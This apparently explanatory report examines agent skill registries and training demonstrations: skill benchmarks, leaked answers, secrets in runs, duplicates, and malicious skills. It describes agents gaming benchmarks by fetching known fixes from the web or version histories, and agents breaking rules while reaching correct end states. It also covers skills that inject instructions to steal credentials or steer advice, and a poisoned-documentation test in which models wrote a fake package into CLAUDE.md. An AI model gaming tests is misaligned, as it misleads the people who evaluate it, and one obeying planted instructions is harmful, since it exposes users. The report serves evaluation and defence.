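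| What the agent had | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked skills, with orders to load them all | 55.4% | 38.5% | 41.2% |
| Hand-picked skills, free to choose | 51.2% | 38.9% | 31.6% |
| Search of the collection, hand-picked skills included | 40.1% | 33.5% | 26.7% |
| Search of the collection, hand-picked skills removed | 38.4% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
| No skills | 35.4% | 21.8% | 20.5% |

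In another condition, the agents had the hand-picked skills mixed with others from the collection, usually five skills in total. Claude's pass rate dropped from 51.2% to 43.5%, while Qwen's rose slightly to 33.7%. Claude loaded all the hand-picked skills in 49% of runs when it had only those skills, and in 31% when it had the mixture.

Searching caused further losses. The best method let the agent try several queries, read the results and refine its search. It found 65.5% of the hand-picked skills within its top five results, compared with 47.0% for a single query based on the task description. After the hand-picked skills were removed, Claude loaded any skill in only 16% of runs.

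Liu and colleagues conclude that irrelevant skills can mislead weaker models, because Kimi and Qwen did worse than they had without skills. But the differences were only 2.0 and 0.8 points, or about five and two of 252 runs, and could easily be due to chance. Claude's remaining gain of 3.0 points is also too small to be sure of. Most of the benefit did disappear, however, when agents had to rely on whatever skills the public had published.

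*Evolving to Match Capabilities* (2026) gives somewhat better evidence about weak models. It reports on 103 pairings of tasks and skills in which stronger models had benefited. The skills raised those models' results by up to 31.1 points, but barely changed the results of weak models and lowered those of the weakest. The gains for strong models partly reflect how the researchers chose the pairings, but that choice gives no similar reason to expect the weakest model to do worse.

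Liu and colleagues also argue that SkillsBench makes skills look better than they are. For a task about counting flood days at river gauges, the three attached skills specified which data service to use, where to find the flood thresholds and the code for counting the days. Li and colleagues rejected skills that contained a task's own constants or exact commands, but a skill can pass that check and still describe nearly the whole solution if its subject is close enough to the task. This matters less to a company that writes skills for its own routine work, because it wants them to match its tasks closely.

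Public skills did somewhat better on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks not designed around skills. Searching the collection raised Claude's pass rate from 57.7% to 61.4% and Kimi's from 46.6% to 50.6%, while Qwen's fell from 44.7% to 44.2%. When the agents first attempted the task and then rewrote the skills they had found, the rates reached 65.5%, 56.2% and 49.1%. The same rewriting did not help Claude on SkillsBench with the hand-picked skills removed, which suggests that agents can improve skills this way only when they have found a relevant one.

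Whether a large collection is a problem in itself is less clear. In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave agents the right skills for a task mixed with unrelated or similar ones. As the pool grew from 5 skills to 100, the right skills fell from 29.6% to 3.3% of those the agents opened, but task success changed little, from 36.4% to 39.3%. Agents often opened the right skill along with several others, some of which were also useful. Even the smallest pool contained distractors, so the experiment can't measure the harm done by the first few.

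Better tests of ordinary use are being developed. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) proposes comparing no skill, a hand-picked skill and automatic selection from an installed library, but has not yet reported results. *Skill-Venus* (2026) introduces 250 tasks and, where a task uses several skills, removes one at a time to measure what each contributes. Registries could use the same method to find a bad skill in a popular bundle.

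### Why a successful demonstration can still be wrong

A tester can run a skill again, but a demonstration is a record of a past run. Testers usually check whether that run ended correctly. Suppose an agent overwrites an original expense report, notices the mistake, restores a backup and then produces the right total. The final files are correct, so the run passes, and a model trained on it learns to imitate the overwriting too. An attacker can also pass this check by hiding a harmful action in a run that completes its task.

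*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls a run a corrupt success if it reaches the correct end state by breaking the rules. The researchers scored each run as

U′ = U × I₁ × I₂ × … × I₆,

where U is 1 for a correct end state and each I is 1 if the run met one of six requirements, such as keeping to the user's intent. One breach makes the whole score zero. About 27% of GPT-5's successes were corrupt by this standard. For a Mistral model, the figures were 76% on retail tasks and 78% on airline tasks.

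Some rule breaches matter more than others. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined runs with a perfect outcome score. In 128 of 140 runs by Claude, the agent wrote to the user and called a tool in the same message. The rules prohibited this, but it often made no difference to the result. The paper also found 11 cases in which an agent did a sum in its reply instead of using the required calculator. One of the sums was 248 + 259, and the agent got it right, but a model that learned this habit could get a harder sum wrong.

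### What bad steps do to trained agents

Several experiments have compared models trained on runs chosen in different ways. *ClawTrack* (2026) collected about 20,000 runs and trained models of three sizes on 5,000 of them. One version of each model learned from a random sample of runs with correct outcomes, and the other from the runs whose individual steps scored best. The second version did better at every size, by 10, 16 and 19 points on a measure of success within three attempts. Both versions had the same amount of data and the same training settings, but the high-scoring runs may also have covered different tasks. Scoring the steps added about 21% to the input tokens the agents had used.

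Repetition in a demonstration can be especially damaging. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) describes coding runs in which the agent passed every test but kept reading files in small pieces. Training on some of these runs made the model much worse, since each near-identical action counted as another example to copy. The researchers removed any run with the same action three times in a row or at least 20 consecutive file-reading commands. A collection could apply this filter with almost no computation.

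A filter based only on behaviour has weaknesses too. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) compared selecting runs by behaviour with selecting them by outcome, for agents that train other models. Selecting by behaviour gave a higher overall score (30.66 against 26.13) and more reliable agents, which completed at least one successful training run in all 12 settings instead of 10. But it brought improvements in only 7 of the 12 settings, against 8 for selecting by outcome.

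Developers don't have to discard a whole run because of one bad step. They can have the training program skip that step, as the AgentNet team did, which is called masking. The program then increases

Σ mₜ log p(aₜ | o₁, a₁, …, oₜ),

where mₜ is 0 for a bad action and 1 for any other. The bad action stays in the record that the model reads.

*SWE-Lego* (2026) improved a coding model by more than two points by masking steps that had caused error messages. It left steps unmasked if the errors came from running tests or reproducing a bug, because programmers cause those errors on purpose. The improvement is modest given the noise in such measurements. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that two evaluations of the same coding model could differ by up to 4.8%.

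Removing every error from demonstrations can make the agents trained on them worse. *RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026) trained agents to analyse satellite and aerial images. Agents trained on flawless expert runs handled real tools less well than agents trained on successful runs that included failures and recoveries. Masking the failed actions let agents learn from the recoveries without learning the mistakes.

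Bad steps can be hard to identify. *Iris* (2026), which trained an agent to search for information, warns that a search that looks wasteful by itself is often reasonable exploration. It limited its language-model judge to masking at most 10% of the agent's turns in any run, to keep the judge from removing too much.

Failed runs also need clear labels when developers turn runs into skills. Jiang, Huang and colleagues had a model write skills from five runs of a task and tested the skills on the same task. On SkillsBench, Codex passed 50.8% of the time without a skill. Skills based on five successes raised this to 72.5%, and skills based on five failures lowered it to 45.0%. The gain would probably be smaller on new tasks.

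They then hid the outcomes from the model that wrote the skills. When that model worked from three successful runs and two failed ones, Gemini CLI passed 74.6% of the time on Terminal-Bench 2 if the model was told which runs had failed and 40.0% if it was not, compared with 50.0% with no skill. A genuine failure can therefore be useful in a collection as long as it is labeled as one.

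## Checking for test answers, private data and machine-written text

A skill can also do well in a paired test because it contains the answers. Suppose a benchmark task is to total a folder of November expense reports, and the correct total is €1,284.50. A skill that includes this figure will make almost every agent pass, but it will be useless for December's reports. It does little harm to ordinary users who install it, but it misleads people who choose a skill or an agent by its score.

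Something similar happened on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard. According to a statement from Terminal-Bench, an agent called ForgeCode starts by writing an instruction file for itself, AGENTS.md. In several runs it downloaded the task's solution from the internet and saved it there, and the maintainers changed those scores to zero. They had also removed an agent whose program file contained encrypted solutions, which a text search would not have found. Terminal-Bench now requires a recording of every passing run so that a language model can check for copied solutions.

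### The SkillsBench leakage audit

Before a maintainer read a submission to SkillsBench, an agent built on Claude Code checked its skills for leaked answers. Li and colleagues barred skills from containing file names, paths or constants from the task, command sequences that solve it, references to particular tests, or expected outputs. Contributors also had to base their skills on public repositories or earlier experience instead of writing them for the benchmark.

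Here is how these rules would apply to five lines in a skill for the November task:

| Line in the skill | Result |
|---|---|
| "The total is 1,284.50 euros." | Rejected: expected output |
| "Start with claims_nov_07.csv." | Rejected: file name from the task |
| "Multiply dollar amounts by 0.9217." | Rejected: constant from the task |
| "If the first number in any date is above 12, the day comes first." | Allowed |
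| "Amounts in brackets are refunds, so subtract them." | Allowed |

The last line is a borderline case. Accountants often put negative amounts in brackets, so the advice is true and useful. But if the only difficulty in the benchmark task were that three amounts are in brackets, the line would be most of the solution, even though it contains nothing specific to the task. The flood-day skills that Liu and colleagues criticised raise the same problem.

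A tester can investigate by changing the task. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, propose this for models that have learned the pattern of a benchmark's questions. Before scoring, the tester chooses changes that should not affect the ability under test, such as new names and numbers, and then reports results for both versions. For a skill, the quantity of interest is

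L = Δ(original) − Δ(changed),

where Δ is the gain from the skill. A skill that contains the November total might gain 60 points on the original task and nothing on the changed one, so L would be 60. The refund line would gain about the same on both if the changed reports also had refunds, and less if they were a typical sample from real offices. It is therefore sound advice, but the benchmark exaggerates how much it helps with expense reports in general. A registry should accept the line, and a benchmark's maintainers should add reports without refunds. This test is expensive, because measuring L as precisely as a single gain takes about four times as many runs in total.

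Authors can rewrite some borderline lines. *SkillRevise* (2026), a method for improving model-written skills, lets paths and values stay in a skill only as things to look up or check. Under this rule, "Multiply dollar amounts by 0.9217" would become "find the exchange rate in the report's header". A manual audit found no direct answers in the skills the project kept, although repeated feedback from a task's tests can still fit a skill too closely to those tests.

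The audit tries to exclude some content that closely resembles what makes skills score well. Li and colleagues examined the skills for the ten tasks with the largest gains, which averaged 67 points. These skills had scripts with tuned default settings, file-format details that the tests check, and descriptions that closely matched the task. Li and colleagues recommend that skill authors include such details. A user whose files must meet a strict format needs this help, but in a benchmark it is hard to distinguish from coaching for the test.

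Outsiders can judge such cases only if they can read the skills. *SkillBuffBench* has nearly the same leakage rule, but several of its skills belong to collaborators, so the paper describes only what each one is for.

### Agents that look up the answers

An agent can find test answers without help from a skill. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study for the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain examined 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which agents fix real bugs from public software projects. Programmers have already fixed these bugs, so the solutions are often online. A language model that read the runs found that the agent had retrieved the fix from the web in 57% of them and from the project's version history in 9%. Of the successful runs, 63% used a retrieved fix.

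Jain then removed the version histories and blocked internet access except to sites that supply software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. About 55% of all runs had passed with a retrieved fix, but Opus 4.8 lost only 14 points, which suggests it could have fixed most of those bugs itself. Losing access to ordinary documentation may also have caused some of the drop.

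NIST, the US standards agency, found much less copying in its own evaluation logs. It occurred in at least 0.1% of runs on SWE-bench Verified, an earlier set of 500 bugs, and at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. The rate depends on the model and its instructions. Jain saw more attempts when the prompt told agents to work without stopping.

The problem extends beyond code. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested web-searching agents on six sets of medical questions. Answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set, were available online. One agent scored 97.5% on MedMCQA questions where it retrieved the answer, compared with 84.4% where it found only signs of the benchmark, such as its name in a web address. Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks raised scores by up to 4%. On one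 dataset, their contamination detector had 100% precision and 83.3% recall, but it flagged only ten search steps, so the recall figure is very rough.

Copied answers can also spoil a collection of demonstrations. An agent that copies a fix passes the same tests as one that works out the fix itself, so a filter for successful runs keeps both runs. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes training runs in which models took fixes from version histories or copied working code from leftover build folders. The researchers deleted the histories and folders from the environments and protected the test files from changes.

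Such runs earned rewards during training at the AI company Poolside, according to *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* by Adams, Patankar and Martin. The score of Poolside's Laguna M.1 model on SWE-bench Pro jumped 20% over a weekend, to about 64%, because the agent was finding the solutions in the version histories. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) adds that all four agent benchmarks Poolside used could leak answers through version histories or web searches.

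A benchmark's maintainers cannot guarantee in advance that no agent will look up an answer, so Angulo and colleagues recommend recording contamination controls with each score. Contributors of demonstrations could likewise state whether the agent had internet access and whether the environment included the project's later history.

### Test tasks in published runs

Researchers publish benchmark runs so that others can check their scores, but those runs often contain solutions. Li and colleagues released their SkillsBench runs. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) uses a public collection of 5,000 runs that covers all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The collection is useful for studying agents, but a developer who trains a model on it can no longer use the benchmark as a fair test of that model. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no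 longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI called the benchmark increasingly contaminated and recommended SWE-bench Pro, on which Jain found a lot of copying.

NIST suggests that developers share written solutions only on request, to keep them out of training data, but this makes it harder for outsiders to check results. At a minimum, a collection should label all benchmark runs with the benchmark's name, so that training programs can leave those runs out.

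Checks for unlabelled test material usually start with matching text. *Tmax* (2026) counted a training task as overlapping if its description shared 13 consecutive tokens with a benchmark task. Only one of the published datasets it compared with Terminal-Bench 2.0 had any overlap, at 0.5% of its tasks. *daVinci-Prover* (2026), which trained an agent to prove theorems, found 29 of its 2,137 test problems (1.36%) in the training data before filtering. Both checks can miss reworded test questions, so the true figures may be higher.

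Looser matching catches more contaminated entries but can also remove many good ones. *What Should We Remove?* (2026) examined training data for reasoning models and found that 88% of the sampled items removed at a similarity threshold of 0.80 were false alarms. Exact matching removed none of the 80 items sampled for it. Only a policy that examined possible matches further kept both precision and recall above 90% on new data.

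*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a pipeline that looks for test items in training data by counting shared sequences of 8 and 13 words and comparing embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). To save computation, only pairs that score high enough on either measure go to a language model, which decides whether the training item is contaminated. However, the pipeline checks only the user's request or the prompt. In a recorded run, a test answer could also be in a web page the agent opened or the code it wrote, so checks on a collection of demonstrations would have to cover those too.

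A task's origin is further evidence of whether a dataset overlaps with a test. Datasets name the same task differently, so *Arctic-SWE* (2026) compared software projects instead of task names. One of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified appeared in its training data, but with different bugs. A dataset that shares no projects with a test may still be related to it. *ThunderSync* (2026) notes that new bug reports for SWE-smith, a collection of coding tasks, were generated using a report from SWE-bench Verified as a style example.

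Material made from a contaminated run may also be contaminated. *TrajLong* (2026), which turned agents' runs into questions and answers, discarded a whole run and every question based on it if any part matched a benchmark. A registry could apply this rule to skills that a model wrote from recorded runs if each skill lists its sources.

### Keys and personal details

A recording captures whatever the agent sees, including things nobody meant to share. A command that lists a folder can reveal a user's name in the file path, and opening a settings file can reveal an access key. Publishing the key may let a stranger use the owner's account.

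Authors also leave secrets in skills. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (*ClawHub Security Signals*, 2026) released a dataset of 67,453 skills collected from ClawHub on 31 May 2026, mainly to study disagreements between security scanners. Before release, they searched it with TruffleHog, a program that recognises passwords and access keys by their form, and redacted 387 secret-like values. Even if each value came from a different skill, only 0.6% of the skills would be affected. Some values may have been harmless, such as made-up example keys that look real.

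A second TruffleHog scan found no remaining secrets, but it would miss any kind of key that the first scan could not detect. The redaction also protects only the released dataset. The original skills were already public, so an author who had published a working key would still need to cancel it.

This rate is a poor guide to recorded runs, because people write skills for others to read, whereas a recording can include an entire working session. Personal details are also harder to recognise than keys. An expense entry such as "dinner with Anna Weber, client visit, Graz" has no fixed form, and the agent may repeat the name in a file title or a later message. Replacing the name with "Person 1" throughout keeps the run understandable, but a text scanner will not find the name in a screenshot. The AgentNet reviewers avoided some of this work by rejecting recordings with private information.

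An operator can estimate a scanner's recall by planting fake secrets in a copy of the data and counting how many the scanner finds. If it finds all 300 planted keys of one kind, its miss rate for similar keys is probably below 1%. Even a 1% miss rate would leave about 200 secrets undetected in a collection of 10,000 runs with two secrets each. The test doesn't measure recall for kinds of secret the operator didn't plant.

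A company's private skill can leak through recordings of an agent's runs, even if they contain no keys or names. *Agent Skills Matter* (2026) describes how an attacker can give ordinary-looking tasks to an agent with the skill, compare its visible runs with those of an agent without it, and reconstruct the skill's instructions from the differences. On average, the reconstructed skills raised success rates by 6.88 points over using no skill. Redaction would not prevent the leak, because the agent's normal actions reveal the procedure.

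### Copied entries

People often copy a skill into their own project, sometimes with a new name or a few changed lines. If the original author later corrects a mistake, it remains in the copies. A user who finds the same advice in five skills may also think five authors reached it independently, when four copied the first. An agent that searches the collection could make the same error.

Each copy counts as another training example. If 40 of 1,000 recordings are copies of one faulty run, that run supplies 4% of the examples. Removing all but one copy would reduce its share to about 0.1%.

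Available counts of skills do not measure how common copying is. The two million skills that Li and colleagues counted include an unknown number of duplicates from different sources. Koc and colleagues began with 187,423 public records from ClawHub and ended with 67,478 after standardising them and keeping only the latest versions. A raw download can therefore make a registry look much larger than it is, but the drop in records does not measure copying between authors.

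Digests identify exact copies cheaply, since identical files have the same digest. Removing extra spaces and line breaks first also catches copies that differ only in layout. To find near-duplicates, a program can split each text into overlapping sequences of three words and calculate

J = (sequences in both texts) / (sequences in either text).

"Save the result under a new name" and "save the total under a new name" each have five three-word sequences. They share two of the eight different sequences, so J is 0.25. Changing one word in a 1,000-word skill with no repeated sequences would give a J of about 0.99.

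This measure misses reworded or translated copies. Embeddings can catch some of these, but they may also match two independent skills on the same subject. Standard headings and licence notices cause false matches too. Before comparing items, the Nemotron pipeline removes text that recurs throughout a dataset.

Deleting every near-duplicate would be a mistake, because one of a pair may be a correction, or an attacker's clone with one harmful line added. A registry can instead group similar skills, show how they differ, and return only one from each group in a search. A developer can group similar recordings and give each group the weight of a single example.

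### Machine-written entries

A model can repeat the same mistake in many entries that share little wording, so a search for duplicates may not connect them. Untested skills that models wrote for themselves also lowered scores in the SkillsBench experiments. But machine-written text can be useful training material. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of language models trained on about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text. The largest was competitive with leading open models, although this does not show how it would have done with less synthetic text.

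Programs that claim to detect machine-written text provide only weak evidence of whether a model wrote a skill. Many skills consist of short commands and code, which can look much the same whoever wrote them. A person may also have edited a model's draft, or had a model correct the grammar in their own. SkillsBench used one such program, GPTZero, only on task instructions.

Detectors also flag human writing by mistake. Suppose 100 of 1,000 submissions are machine-written, and a detector catches 80% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It will flag 80 machine-written submissions and miss 20. It will also flag 45 human-written ones, which is 36% of all the submissions it flags. A registry would do better to ask contributors which model they used and test the skill whatever the answer.

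Demonstrations by agents are always machine-made, so what matters most is whether anyone has checked the results. *ZGCM-1* (2026), on an open model for mathematics and web search, describes a set of 22,309 agent runs, of which only 15,748 had passed an automatic check. If someone published the full set without outcome labels, a developer could train on the other 6,561 runs as if they were successes.

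## Recognising malicious, insecure and harmful skills

A skill can be dangerous even if it contains no test answers or private data. Estimates of the share of public skills that are dangerous range from 0.16% to about 25%, mainly because researchers use similar words for different things.

### Who attacks whom

Malicious skills, the poisoned entries in a skill registry, attack the people who install them. One might be advertised as a video summariser but also copy the user's passwords to a stranger's server.

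An insecure skill has a weakness that an attacker could exploit. For example, it might have the agent install the newest version of a software library without checking it. If an attacker takes over the library, every user of the skill is exposed.

A harmful-purpose skill, such as one for writing fraudulent investment letters, does what its description promises, but the result hurts people other than its user. The user is the attacker, and the victims may never have heard of the registry.

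| Kind of skill | Who gets hurt | What a reviewer has to show | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | The user | Behaviour that secretly serves someone else | Remove it and check the author's other entries |
| Insecure | The user, if an attacker finds the opening | The weakness | Ask the author to fix it |
| Harmful purpose | Other people | That its stated function breaks a written rule | Refuse it under that rule |

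A registry that treats every insecure skill as an attack will ban careless authors who could have fixed their work. If a registry checks only for attacks on users, it will publish skills that openly help their users commit fraud.

### The case of a security-testing skill

Suppose a skill helps a company find weak passwords on its own servers. It lists the accounts, tries common passwords on each, and writes a report. Security professionals call this penetration testing. Like an attacker's program, the skill has to read credentials and probe machines.

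If the skill also sends the passwords to its author without telling the user, it is malicious. If it saves the report in a folder that the whole office can open, it is insecure. If its description offers access to other people's accounts, it has a harmful purpose. If it has none of these faults, it is an ordinary professional tool, although a reviewer cannot tell from reading it whether a user will run it on someone else's server.

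Researchers have classified security skills in conflicting ways. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) initially flagged 67.4% of the 89 security skills in one of their samples as vulnerable. They then reviewed the 60 flagged skills by hand. About 68% behaved like legitimate tools, and the rest had real faults such as hidden data transfers or misleading descriptions. After this review, they estimated that 21.4% of security skills were vulnerable.

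In *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran suspicious skills and cleared many penetration-testing tools after review. But *HarmfulSkillBench* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues) counts a password-cracking skill as harmful because AI companies' usage policies prohibit cyberattacks. A legitimate security-testing skill could therefore be labelled vulnerable in one dataset, harmless in another and harmful in a third.

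### Counting risky patterns

The figure of about a quarter comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues. In December 2025 they collected skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two sites that gather skills from public code repositories, and analysed 31,132 of them. They searched for 14 patterns, including hidden instructions, scripts that download and run other programs, and software libraries listed without a fixed version. They picked out candidates with a rule-based scanner and a set of language classifiers, then used a language model to assess each one in context.

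At least one pattern appeared in 26.1% of the skills. Liu, Wang and colleagues sorted these by their most serious pattern:

| Most serious pattern | Share of all skills | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High severity | 5.2% | Deliberately scrambled code |
| Medium severity | 8.1% | Data sent to an outside address |
| Low severity | 12.8% | Libraries without fixed versions |

Nearly half of the flagged skills thus had only faults that usually come from carelessness.

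To test the method, two security researchers labelled 200 other skills without seeing its results. They judged 63 to be vulnerable. The method caught 52 of these, a recall of 82.5%, and wrongly flagged eight good skills, so its precision was 52 / 60, or 86.7%. These errors can be used to correct the overall figure. If f is the share of skills flagged, r the recall and s the share of good skills that the method correctly passes, the estimated true share is

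p = (f + s − 1) / (r + s − 1).

With s at 94.2%, this gives (0.261 + 0.942 − 1) / (0.825 + 0.942 − 1), or 26.5%. The missed skills and the false alarms almost cancel out. Allowing for other sources of error, Liu, Wang and colleagues estimate that the true share is between 23% and 30%.

The precision and recall apply to finding any vulnerability, not to recognising malice. Liu, Wang and colleagues say the high-severity patterns strongly suggest malicious intent, but a fixed rule set each pattern's severity. For example, code that reads login tokens counts as high severity whatever the reason. When the researchers examined the 87 riskiest skills by hand, only 23 showed clear signs of malice. If the same proportion held for all 1,619 high-severity skills, about 1.4% of the whole collection would be malicious. This estimate is probably too high for the skills they could examine, since the 87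 were the riskiest.

However, 17% of the skills first found had disappeared before they could be analysed. Malicious skills may have been overrepresented among those that disappeared, because site operators delete the malicious ones they discover.

### Counting confirmed attacks

Liu, Chen and colleagues wanted proof of hostile behaviour. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from the same two sites and narrowed them down in stages:

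| Stage | Skills left |
|---|---|
| Collected | 98,380 |
| Matched a suspicious pattern in text or code | 4,287 |
| Did something suspicious when run | 762 |
| Judged malicious by two reviewers | 157 |

The reviewers ran each of the 4,287 candidates in an isolated container with fake passwords and access keys. Software recorded which files each skill opened and which servers it contacted. If a calculator skill sent one of the fake keys to an unknown server, the reviewers had direct evidence of theft. They confirmed 157 malicious skills, or 0.16% of the collection.

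This is a minimum, because Liu, Chen and colleagues never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern, and each run lasted at most 60 seconds. They later reviewed 413 of the candidates they had not confirmed and found that 1.9% were attacks that unfold over several sessions. At that rate, they missed about 80 attacks among the candidates, which would bring the total rate to 0.24%.

The larger uncertainty concerns the 93.2% of reviewed candidates that contained code that had not activated in time. This code might be an attack set to start on a certain date, or a feature the author never finished. If all of it were hostile, the malicious share would be about 4%.

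The initial search flagged 4.4% of the skills, close to the 5.2% that Liu, Wang and colleagues had placed in their high-severity tier a month earlier. The two studies drew on the same sites, so the gap between 5.2% and 0.16% comes mostly from the different evidence they required.

### The attacks on ClawHub

Much higher counts of malicious skills come from ClawHub. Koi, a security company, audited all 2,857 skills then on the registry and found 341 malicious ones, or 11.9% (*ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting*, 2026). It attributed 335 of them to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. By 16 February 2026 Koi had found 824 malicious skills, but the registry had grown to more than 10,700, so the share had fallen to just under 8%.

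Koi sells protection against such skills and used the report to advertise a free scanner, so it had a reason to stress the danger. It also published the name of every skill in the first audit, which lets others check the list.

*Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), from Snyk, another security company with a scanner, provides a partial check. Eight skills that Snyk had confirmed as malicious were still available on ClawHub when the paper was published, and four of their names are also on Koi's list.

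Snyk analysed 3,984 skills and found a critical problem in 13.4%, but confirmed only 76 (1.9%) as malicious. It did not have time to review every flagged skill by hand. Its detector for suspicious downloads, which ClawHavoc depended on, flagged 10.9% of ClawHub, or more than 400 skills. Much of the difference between Snyk's 76 and Koi's 341 may therefore be skills that Snyk had not yet reviewed by hand.

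Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also scanned the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh:

| Problem detected | Top 100 on skills.sh | All of ClawHub | Confirmed malicious skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious downloads | 0% | 10.9% | 100% |
| Malicious code | 0% | 5.3% | 100% |
| Hidden or deceptive instructions | 0% | 2.6% | 91% |
| Unsafe handling of credentials | 5% | 7.1% | 63% |
| Use of untrusted outside content | 9% | 17.7% | 54% |

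The table does not show that skills.sh is safer than ClawHub, because it compares the most popular skills on skills.sh with every skill on ClawHub, including those that almost nobody used. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also warn that the comparison is difficult. A fair test would compare the top 100 skills, or random samples, from both sites.

The popular skills had no critical problems, but some were insecure, such as those that read public web content where an attacker could leave instructions. Popularity is weak evidence that a skill is safe, because attackers can inflate download counts, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues saw malicious skills with many downloads.

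### Which figure to use

Each count is useful for a different decision:

| Question | Best available figure |
|---|---|
| How many skills have something a security reviewer should look at? | 26.1% (Liu, Wang and colleagues) |
| How many have been caught attacking users on large sites that gather skills? | At least 0.16% (Liu, Chen and colleagues) |
| How bad can a young registry become during a campaign? | 11.9% (Koi) |
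| How many of the most-used skills on skills.sh had a critical problem? | None of 100 (Beurer-Kellner and colleagues) |

Operators need the first figure to plan how many reviewers to hire, because reviewers also have to read the false alarms and careless mistakes. When deciding how quickly to respond to a wave of uploads, operators should plan for something like ClawHavoc.

Counts of malicious skills also depend heavily on a few prolific attackers. ClawHavoc accounted for 98% of the malicious skills in Koi's first audit, and a single attacker published 85 of the 157 that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed. The 335 ClawHavoc skills made up nearly 12% of ClawHub, but they would be only 0.3% of the 98,380 skills in the larger study. Registries should therefore report how many separate campaigns they find, as well as how many malicious skills.

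*MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) reports that some scanners flag many unfamiliar harmless skills and others miss many malicious ones, which adds to the confusion. A particular user's chance of installing a malicious skill depends on what they search for, so none of these percentages measures it. Someone looking for cryptocurrency tools on ClawHub in February 2026 faced a much higher risk than someone looking for help with spreadsheets.

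### What the malicious skills did

Most of the attackers wanted passwords, access keys or money. Of the 157 skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed as malicious, 110 fetched and ran outside programs without trying to override the agent's instructions, and these often collected credentials and sent them to the attacker. Another 16 overrode the agent's instructions without fetching programs, usually to control the agent, and eight did both.

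The ClawHavoc skills had professional-looking documentation that listed things to install before the skill would work. One of the listed items was malware that could steal saved passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Koi classed 111 of the skills as cryptocurrency tools, such as wallet trackers. Another 57 offered help with YouTube, and 29 had names similar to ClawHub's.

The attacker behind the 85 skills imitated a different brand in each, but all 85 contained the same reassurance that the user's credentials would stay private.

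Liu, Chen and colleagues found 84.2% of the faults in their malicious skills in SKILL.md, so reviewers who read only the scripts would have missed most of them. They also found that 115 of the 157 skills (73%) did something their documentation gave no hint of. A check for undeclared behaviour could catch many attacks, but some malicious skills are open about what they do and depend on nobody reading closely.

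Some later attacks are harder to classify. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills on ClawHub between February and May 2026 that the registry's checks had not blocked. Three delivered data-stealing programs. Another was presented as an adviser on banks and brokers, but its instructions required the agent to always use links that earned the skill's publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommended products without changing the skill.

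Commission links are common and often legitimate. If the publisher had disclosed the commission and the skill had compared products fairly, a reviewer might have called it biased but not malicious. Instead, the user received what looked like the agent's own advice, and the publisher profited from it.

The fifth skill had agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's account to launch a new token. The operator could buy the token cheaply before anyone else and sell it later at a profit. The scheme could hurt both the agents' owners and the outsiders who bought the token, so the skill was both malicious and harmful. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them.

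### A test with poisoned documentation

Text can mislead an agent even when no program comes with it. Shmueli (2026), in *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great*, tested this with Context Hub, the collection of programming documents for agents. Shmueli discloses in the article that he or she develops LAP, a competing product that accepts no community contributions, and therefore had an interest in showing that such contributions are dangerous. However, a simple text-matching program scored the results, rather than a person.

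Shmueli wrote two false guides, one for the payment service Stripe and one for Plaid, which connects apps to bank accounts. Each guide contained steps for the agent to add a software package that did not exist and record it as a requirement in CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that Claude Code reads in later sessions. An attacker could publish a harmful package under the invented name and wait for developers to install it.

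Three of Anthropic's models each worked through both guides, for a total of 80 runs per model:

| Model | Added the package to the project's files | Added it to CLAUDE.md | Warned the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 100% | 89% | 0% |
| Sonnet | 44% | 58% | 48% |
| Opus | 0% | 19% | 49% |

Opus, the most capable of the three, never added the package to the program or its list of required software, but it wrote the false requirement into CLAUDE.md in 15 of the 40 Stripe runs. Other developers who copied the project would receive that file, and their agents might follow the requirement. Sonnet sometimes warned the user about the package and added it anyway.

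The agents had instructions to look up documents in Context Hub before writing code and to follow the setup steps they found, which made compliance more likely. Agents instructed to check unfamiliar packages might have done better.

The test also provides little evidence about Context Hub's human reviewers, because Shmueli served the guides from a local disk and never submitted them. Shmueli reports that the project accepted changes to its documents within hours while three proposed security fixes went unreviewed. Quick acceptance would help an attacker, but a reviewer might still have noticed a package that does not exist.

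### How agents handle risky skills

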